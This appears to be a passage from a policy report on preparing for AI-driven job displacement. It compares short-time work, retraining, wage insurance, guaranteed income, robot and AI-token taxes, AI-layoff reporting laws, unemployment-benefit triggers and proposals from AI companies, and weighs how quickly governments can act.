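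Germany's short-time work scheme is meant to prevent layoffs. A firm with too little work cuts hours instead of staff, and the state replaces 60% of the lost take-home pay, or 67% for parents. The scheme covered about 1.4 million workers at its peak in 2009 and 6 million in April 2020. In 2020 it cost about €22 billion, or roughly €7,500 for a year's coverage of one worker. *Does Short-Time Work Save Jobs?* (Balleer et al., 2016) found that the scheme's permanent rules saved jobs in the recession of 2008–2009, while temporary extensions had no clear effect. People in very small part-time jobs, many of them low-paid, do not qualify.

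Short-time work suits a brief fall in demand. If software has permanently taken over half of a department's work, the scheme only delays the layoffs. Giulia Giupponi and Camille Landais (2023) found that a similar scheme in Italy kept people in work only until the money ran out. A delay could still be useful if workers used the free hours to train for something else.

### Danish job-search help and training

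Denmark spends around 2% of its national income on active labour market programmes, which help people into work, while the United States spends about 0.1%. In a Danish experiment in 2005–2006, newly unemployed people in two counties had to attend a job-search course and frequent meetings with an adviser. *How to Help Unemployed Find Jobs Quickly* (Graversen and van Ours, 2008) found that this reduced the typical spell of unemployment from 14 weeks to 11.5. The trial included nearly everyone who claimed benefits, whatever they had earned before.

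In *Estimating Equilibrium Effects of Job Search Assistance* (2018), Pieter Gautier and colleagues re-examined the experiment and found that unemployed people in the same counties who did not get the help took longer to find work than before. Participants had found jobs partly at their expense. Gautier and colleagues concluded that extending the programme to everyone would do more harm than good, although an ordinary evaluation would have recommended it.

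Training may avoid some of this problem if it moves people into occupations that are short of workers. Danish jobseekers get caseworkers more or less at random, and some caseworkers recommend courses more often than others. Anders Humlum and colleagues (2023) used these differences to find that classroom training raised employment two years after the job loss, largely among people who changed occupation.

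### Guaranteed income

A guaranteed income gives people regular cash without requiring them to look for work. In the largest recent American trial, the research organisation OpenResearch gave 1,000 low-income adults in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years. It gave a comparison group of 2,000 people $50 a month. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, helped to fund the trial.

In *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024), Eva Vivalt and colleagues reported that people who received $12,000 a year became 2 percentage points less likely to work and worked about 1.3 fewer hours a week. Their yearly income, excluding the payments, was about $1,500 lower than the comparison group's, so they were still much better off with the payments included. They did not find better jobs, and there was no clear overall increase in education or training.

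The trial is good evidence that cash supports low-wage workers without causing most of them to stop working, but weak evidence that it helps people move into new occupations. Few of the recipients had just lost a job, and they knew the money would end after three years. Administering payments to millions of people would be fairly easy, but paying every American adult $1,000 a month would cost about $3 trillion a year.

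### Why results from small programmes may not carry over

The next table estimates what it would cost to help all 6.1 million highly exposed workers with low adaptive capacity. They would not all lose their jobs at once, and the prices come from different years, so the figures show only the rough scale.

| Support | Cost per person | Cost for 6.1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Wage insurance, before savings | $3,100 | $19 billion |
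| Industry training like WorkAdvance | $6,000 | $37 billion |
| Unemployment benefits for six months | $10,000 | $61 billion |
| Guaranteed income for one year | $12,000 | $73 billion |
| Trade Adjustment Assistance | $27,000 | $165 billion |

The United States could afford any of these, but the benefits might shrink as the programmes grew. Suppose 100 people compete for 60 vacancies, and a programme helps 10 of them so well that 9 find work instead of 6. The other 90 then fill 51 vacancies instead of 54. In a trial, 90% of participants would find jobs, compared with 57% of the rest, even though the programme had not increased the total number of people in work. In a French experiment across 235 areas, Bruno Crépon and colleagues (2013) found that part of the gain from job-search help came at other jobseekers' expense, especially where jobs were scarce.

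Fewer than 0.3% of Americans who claimed unemployment benefits could get wage insurance, and employers did not know which workers qualified. If every displaced worker had it, employers could offer lower wages and let the government make up part of the difference. Displaced workers could also crowd into the same occupations, as Manning and Aguirre suggest clerks might do in childcare.

Retraining may also work least well when jobs are scarce and people need it most. Hyman, Lahey and colleagues found the highest returns in years when employers were short of workers. David Card and colleagues (2018) reviewed more than 200 evaluations and found larger effects when unemployment was high, so the question is open. But the programmes in that review mostly dealt with ordinary recessions, after which many of the old jobs came back.

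Several of these schemes would also exclude the people whose position in the job market has worsened most since 2022. A graduate who has not found a job has no previous wage to insure, no layoff to certify and usually too little past income to qualify for unemployment benefits. Industry training, general grants or a guaranteed income could still reach that person.

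## Policy preparation since 2016: proposals, laws and lead times

In December 2016, a month before Barack Obama left office, the Executive Office of the President published a detailed plan for responding to automation. The office expected automation to threaten mainly the jobs of lower-paid and less educated people. The plan's three strategies were to invest in AI research, to educate and train Americans for new kinds of work, and to support displaced workers while giving employees more bargaining power.

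Few of the measures depended on low-wage workers losing out first. Longer unemployment benefits or free community college could help a displaced bookkeeper as much as a displaced cashier, and the Executive Office wrote that most of the plan would be worth carrying out even without AI. It argued against replacing existing support with a universal basic income (regular cash payments to everyone) because that would give up on keeping people in work.

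In 2014 the United States spent 0.1% of GDP on active labour market programmes, which help people into work, compared with an average of 0.6% across OECD countries. The American share had more than halved in thirty years. The main training programme paid for about 175,000 people a year. The Executive Office wanted to raise the programme's budget from $3 billion to $18 billion, which at $6,000 a person would train another 2.5 million a year. This increase would have closed only a small part of the gap with the OECD average. American GDP was about $17.6 trillion in 2014, so matching that average would have taken nearly $90 billion more a year.

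Most of the plan failed in Congress or the courts.

| Proposal in 2016 | What happened |
|---|---|
| More federal AI research | Congress passed a national AI research law, in force since January 2021 |
| Preschool for all, two free years of community college | The House passed a preschool plan in 2021 but dropped the college plan; the Senate passed neither |
| Six times as much money for training | About $2.9 billion in 2024, roughly a quarter less than in 2016 after inflation |
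| Twice as many registered apprentices within five years of 2014 | Numbers rose by more than half over ten years |
| At least 26 weeks of unemployment benefits in every state | At least nine states pay for about 16 weeks or less |
| Wage insurance for displaced workers generally | No law; the small scheme for trade-related layoffs closed to new workers in 2022 |
| Trade Adjustment Assistance for automation (an option to explore) | The programme itself lapsed in 2022 |
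| Higher federal minimum wage | Still $7.25 an hour, though many states raised their own |
| Overtime pay for 4.2 million more workers | A judge struck the rule down in 2017 |

The figure for unemployment benefits comes from Latina Lista (2026), which lists Florida, North Carolina and Georgia among the states with the shortest limits. The United States still spends about 0.1% of GDP on active labour market programmes. The main new training measure is a 2025 law that, from July 2026, extends federal student grants to job courses lasting 8 to 15 weeks. These grants could suit a clerk who needs a quick qualification, but they do not replace lost pay during the course.

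### Counting the jobs that AI takes

Several states now ask employers whether AI caused a layoff. They have mostly built on the WARN Act, a 1988 federal law that requires larger employers to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs. The table draws on Giella (2026), *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*.

| Where | What employers must report | Status in early December 2026 |
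|---|---|---|
| New York | Whether AI contributed to a mass layoff | In force since 2025 |
| Connecticut | Whether a mass layoff is connected with AI or other new technology | In force since October 2026 |
| California | Whether AI is responsible for a mass layoff | Signed in September 2026, starts in July 2027 |
| United States (Warner–Hawley bill) | AI-related layoffs, to the Department of Labor | Introduced in the Senate in 2025 and the House in June 2026; not law |

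No employer cited AI in a notice during the first year of New York's rule. Yet American employers blamed AI for 142,393 announced job cuts between January and November 2026, or 21% of the total, according to Challenger, Gray and Christmas, a firm that counts such cuts. Neither figure is a reliable count of displacement, because a company may avoid blaming AI in an official notice but readily tell investors that it is automating. American employers laid off or dismissed more than 1.5 million people in a typical month, so even the larger figure is under 1% of all layoffs and dismissals in that period.

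Layoff notices also don't record reduced hiring, which accounts for most of the decline in employment among young workers in exposed occupations. Representative Sara Jacobs has said the House version of the Warner–Hawley bill would provide data on changes in hiring as well as layoffs, which would make it much more useful. New York's legislature has passed a broader reporting bill for private employers. In late August, supporters were still asking the governor to sign it, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026).

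### Senator Sanders's report

The most alarming official forecast came from Senator Bernie Sanders's staff in October 2025. *The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers* (2025), by the Senate HELP Committee Minority Staff, estimated that AI and automation could destroy nearly 100 million American jobs, or around six in ten, within ten years. Common Dreams lists some of the estimates by occupation: 89% of fast-food workers, 64% of accountants, 47% of truck drivers and 40% of registered nurses.

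These figures deserve little weight. Rinehart (2025), writing for AEI, points out that the staff used ChatGPT to model the losses. The results are at best another measure of exposure, with the same problems of cost, demand and adoption as earlier measures. The figure for fast-food workers is especially hard to believe, because official projections showed employment in that occupation growing.

Not all of Sanders's proposals depend on the forecast. They include profit-sharing, a tax on robots and a 32-hour week with no loss of weekly pay, for which Sanders and Representative Mark Takano promoted a bill in September 2026 (Sataua, 2026, *Bernie Sanders says if AI is coming for workers*). Cutting the week from 40 hours to 32 at the same pay raises the cost of an hour's work by 25%. The Harvard tracker estimates that generative AI saves 2.1% of working hours, enough to shorten a 40-hour week by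 about 50 minutes without reducing output. Unless output per hour rises much further, a 32-hour week would give employers a stronger reason to automate, particularly where a machine is already close to breaking even.

### Taxes on robots and AI

The United States taxes labour more heavily than machines. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated effective tax rates of 25.5% to 33.5% on labour and about 5% on equipment and software. If a person and a machine can each do a job for $40,000 a year before tax, and taxes add 28% to the cost of the person and 5% to that of the machine, the employer pays $51,200 for the person and $42,000 for the machine. The machine would still be cheaper for the employer if it cost $48,000 before tax, so taxes can encourage so-so automation, which replaces workers but does little to raise productivity.

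Bill Gates made a similar argument in August 2026, saying that the tax system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines". He also worries that governments will lose revenue if fewer people earn wages. But Congress has moved in the opposite direction since 2016. Its 2025 tax law permanently lets firms deduct the full cost of new equipment in the first year.

The main argument against a robot tax is that it discourages investment that makes workers more productive. ITIF's *Bernie Sanders’ Worker Dystopia* (2025) blames slow wage growth on low investment and presents AI as the best remedy, although the think tank also supports a federal minimum wage of at least $12. A robot is also hard to define. A tax on mechanical arms would miss the software that replaces clerks, while a tax on all labour-saving equipment would cover tractors and washing machines. A simpler way to correct the tax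 bias towards equipment over labour would be to lower taxes on wages or end the special deductions for equipment.

A temporary robot tax has a better justification. Joao Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles, in *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2022), found that taxing robots can make sense while people who chose routine occupations before automation are still working. Once those workers have retired, the best tax in the model is zero, because newcomers can choose other work. The history of telephone operators supports this distinction between existing workers and newcomers, but young people's recent difficulties suggest that newcomers cannot always adapt easily.

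Recent bills focus on AI companies. Representatives Greg Casar, Sara Jacobs and Valerie Foushee introduced one in August (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). Large AI companies would pay either 2% of the value of their tokens (the small pieces of text that a language model processes) or 3% of their AI revenue, whichever raised more. The rates would increase if unemployment rose above 5%, and the money would fund jobs in construction, child care and elder care.

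At those rates, the tax would raise money but do little to slow displacement. If software costing $5,000 a year can do the work of a clerk on $45,000, a 3% tax adds only $150 to its price. Every $100 billion of taxed revenue would bring in $3 billion, enough to train about 500,000 people at $6,000 each. The tax would also apply both to software that replaces a clerk and to software that helps a nurse write notes.

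Other proposals would raise more money. Sanders wants a one-time 50% tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that would give Americans shares in the companies. Senator Mark Kelly's bill would have the companies that benefit most from AI pay into a trust fund for workers and jobseekers (Office of Senator Mark Kelly, *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share*, 2026). None of these bills is law, and any that Congress does not pass by 3 January 2027 will expire with the current session.

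### Benefits that expand when unemployment rises

Automatic triggers are meant to avoid waiting for Congress. The United States has had one since 1970, in a programme called Extended Benefits, which pays people for longer in states with high unemployment. Its basic trigger has two conditions:

u ≥ 5% and u ≥ 1.2 × v

where u is the share of insured workers claiming benefits over the latest 13 weeks, and v is the average of that share in the same weeks of the previous two years.

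The first condition can be very hard to meet because many unemployed people do not claim benefits. In 2016 fewer than one in three received them. If 30% do, unemployment has to reach roughly 16% before 5% of insured workers are claiming. The condition is easier to meet in a recession, when a larger share of the unemployed usually qualify. States can also choose a trigger that uses the ordinary unemployment rate, but not all have. The problem may be getting worse, since Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* finds that claims in 2026 have not risen with unemployment.

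The second condition suits a recession better than permanent displacement. If unemployment jumps and stays high for three years, it is no longer 20% above its recent level, so the extra benefits stop even though the jobs have not come back.

Senators Ron Wyden and Michael Bennet have been trying to reform unemployment insurance since 2021. Ulin describes their first draft, which guaranteed at least 26 weeks of benefits at 75% of previous pay and extended them automatically in a downturn. They introduced a bill in 2023, and in July 2025 Wyden introduced the U.S. Congress' *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act* (2025) with Bennet's support. The Senate sent the 2025 bill to its Finance Committee, and congress.wiki records no progress since. In October 2026 Wyden proposed another bill, which would double the duration of benefits to 52 weeks if the unemployment rate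 jumped, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026).

### What AI companies propose

OpenAI and Anthropic both want support that grows with disruption. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, from April 2026, includes cash, training and wage insurance that would expand once AI-driven disruption passed a set threshold. OpenAI also proposes a public investment fund that would give every citizen a share of AI's gains, and a shift of taxation from wages towards capital. The list does not specify thresholds or tax rates. Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) reports that some critics called the proposals a cover for "regulatory nihilism".

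Anthropic (2026) published a more specific framework in June, with measures for three levels of unemployment.

| Unemployment | Main measures |
|---|---|
| About 5% | Investment accounts for all Americans, wage insurance, industry training, tax credits for firms that move staff into new roles |
| About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits, payments for people who have used up their benefits or cannot find a first job, rules to slow displacement |
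| Above historical peaks | Lasting income support, public jobs in care and education, possibly new taxes on AI |

Most existing schemes exclude people who cannot find a first job, so the framework's payments for them are unusual and useful. But it would provide these payments only in a severe downturn. If all 6.1 million highly exposed workers with low adaptive capacity lost their jobs at once and none found another, unemployment would rise by 3.6 points in a labour force of about 171 million. That would take the rate from 4.1% to about 7.7%, still well short of 10%. Anthropic also recommends watching pay and other signals, but a national unemployment rate is a poor trigger for aid when job losses are concentrated in a few occupations or among young people.

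The companies also have an interest in which policies governments choose. Anthropic supports rules that slow displacement only if they apply to every firm, and lists taxes on AI use as one option for the most extreme case. Neither company answered when Osmonbekov asked whether it supported the taxes now before Congress.

### Singapore and Sweden

Some other countries pay experienced workers to retrain before or soon after they lose a job. Singapore's SkillsFuture programme, which began in 2015, gives citizens credit to spend on approved courses. In 2024 the government added S$4,000 for everyone aged 40 or over, and since 2025 they have been able to get up to S$3,000 a month while studying full-time. A separate scheme, started in April 2025, pays up to S$6,000 over six months to people who lose their jobs involuntarily, if they had earned no more than S$5,000 a month. That ceiling is close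 to the middle of Singapore's pay range, so it covers many clerks as well as low-wage workers.

Sweden introduced study support for mid-career workers in October 2022. It replaces up to 80% of a worker's pay, subject to a ceiling, for up to 44 weeks of full-time study. Applicants do not need to have lost a job, but they must have worked for at least eight of the previous 14 years, so the scheme cannot help recent graduates. So many people applied at first that the responsible agency took months to decide many cases. Both countries are much smaller than the United States and already had strong links between government, employers and training providers, which probably made the schemes easier to set up.

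### Which measures help under each order of displacement

Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* (2026) argues for targeted, adaptive measures instead of sweeping ones, because AI will affect some workers much more than others. Most of the money spent on a four-day week or a basic income for everyone would go to people whose jobs are safe. Targeted help costs less for each displaced worker and is easier to change as evidence accumulates.

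Policymakers have difficulty knowing whom to target. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* describes a hypothetical government that set up special subsidies for radiologists before demand for them grew. The forecasts of the 2010s could have led to similar mistakes. If Congress had reserved help for occupations above Frey and Osborne's high-risk threshold, industrial truck operators, whose numbers were growing, would have qualified, while hand packers, who lost many jobs, would not. Targeting works better if it depends on what has happened to a person, such as losing a job, taking a large pay cut or searching for months without success. The government then does not have to predict which occupations will shrink or prove that AI was responsible.

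Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner argue that because AI's effects on the economy as a whole are so uncertain, policies that work in several scenarios are especially valuable. The next table rates how well policies would work under each of the four orders of displacement. The ratings are judgements based on who could qualify and what they stand to lose.

| Measure | Lowest-paid first | Middle-paid first | Best-paid first | New entrants first |
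|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt data on hiring, pay and layoffs | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| Cash for any jobseeker, with or without a work record | Helps | Helps | Helps a little | Helps |
| Longer unemployment benefits | Helps those who qualify | Helps | Helps a little | Rarely helps |
| Wage insurance with a pay limit | Helps a little | Helps | Rarely helps | Does not help |
| Training for a particular industry | Helps | Helps some | Rarely helps | Helps |
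| Higher minimum wage | Raises pay but may speed up automation | Helps those who move into low-paid work | Rarely helps | Helps some |
| Training reserved for people on low incomes | Helps | Helps only after a large loss of income | Rarely helps | Helps some |
| Tax on physical robots | May slow displacement | Helps some factory workers | Does not help | Rarely helps |

Cash for any jobseeker and better data are useful under all four orders of displacement, though data helps only if governments act on it. A tax on physical robots depends most on low-wage workers being displaced first, and even then it would not help low-paid clerks. Training reserved for people on low incomes also fits that order best, because a secretary might have to become poor before qualifying. Wage insurance fits it less well because it mainly suits middle-paid workers.

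### How long preparation takes

Jason Goldman, a former White House digital chief who had built internet platforms, recalls watching policy "arrive years after the consequences did" (Office of Senator Mark Kelly, *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act*, 2026). Passing a law is only part of the delay, because somebody also has to provide the money, build the system and, for training, teach the workers.

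| Step | Fast example | Slow example |
|---|---|---|
| Pass a law | Pandemic benefits, March 2020: about a week | Renewal of the main training law after it expired in 2003: 11 years |
| Provide the money | In the same law | The next annual budget: a year or more |
| Build the system | The extra $600 a week in 2020: 25 days to the first payment, on average | California's new benefits system, begun in 2022: five years planned |
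| Train a worker | Short job course: 8 to 15 weeks | Community college degree: two years |

During the pandemic, states paid new unemployment benefits fastest when they could add them to existing payments. The Labor Department's inspector general found that states took an average of 25 days to start paying the extra $600. They took 38 days to start paying self-employed people, whom the ordinary system did not cover, and 50 days for people who had used up their regular benefits. Paying quickly with weak checks also let criminals claim in other people's names. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, later estimated the fraud at $100 billion to $135 billion.

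Congress moved that quickly because millions of people had lost their jobs within days and the cause was obvious. AI displacement has so far been gradual and its causes are disputed, so the slower examples are probably a better guide. If Congress took a year to pass and fund a new national training scheme, agencies took a year to set it up and courses lasted a year, the first workers might finish training after three years. If Congress took six years, as it nearly has already over unemployment insurance, they would finish after eight.

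If an occupation shrinks by a share r each year, the proportion of its jobs that disappears in T years is

1 − (1 − r)^T

The table applies this to the yearly rates of decline given earlier, assuming that they continue.

| Occupation | Yearly decline | Jobs gone after 3 years | Jobs gone after 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cashiers | 1.4% | 4% | 11% |
| Data entry keyers | 7.3% | 20% | 45% |
| Telemarketers | 13.3% | 35% | 68% |

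Even a slow government could have a programme ready before most cashiers' jobs disappeared. For telemarketers, it would probably be too late unless the programme already existed. Expanding an existing programme is much faster because it needs only more money, teachers and places. Congress could also pass a law in advance that releases money when a set trigger is met. To help the people hurt most so far, the trigger would have to respond to a fall in the hiring of young workers, which can continue for years without pushing national unemployment past 5%.
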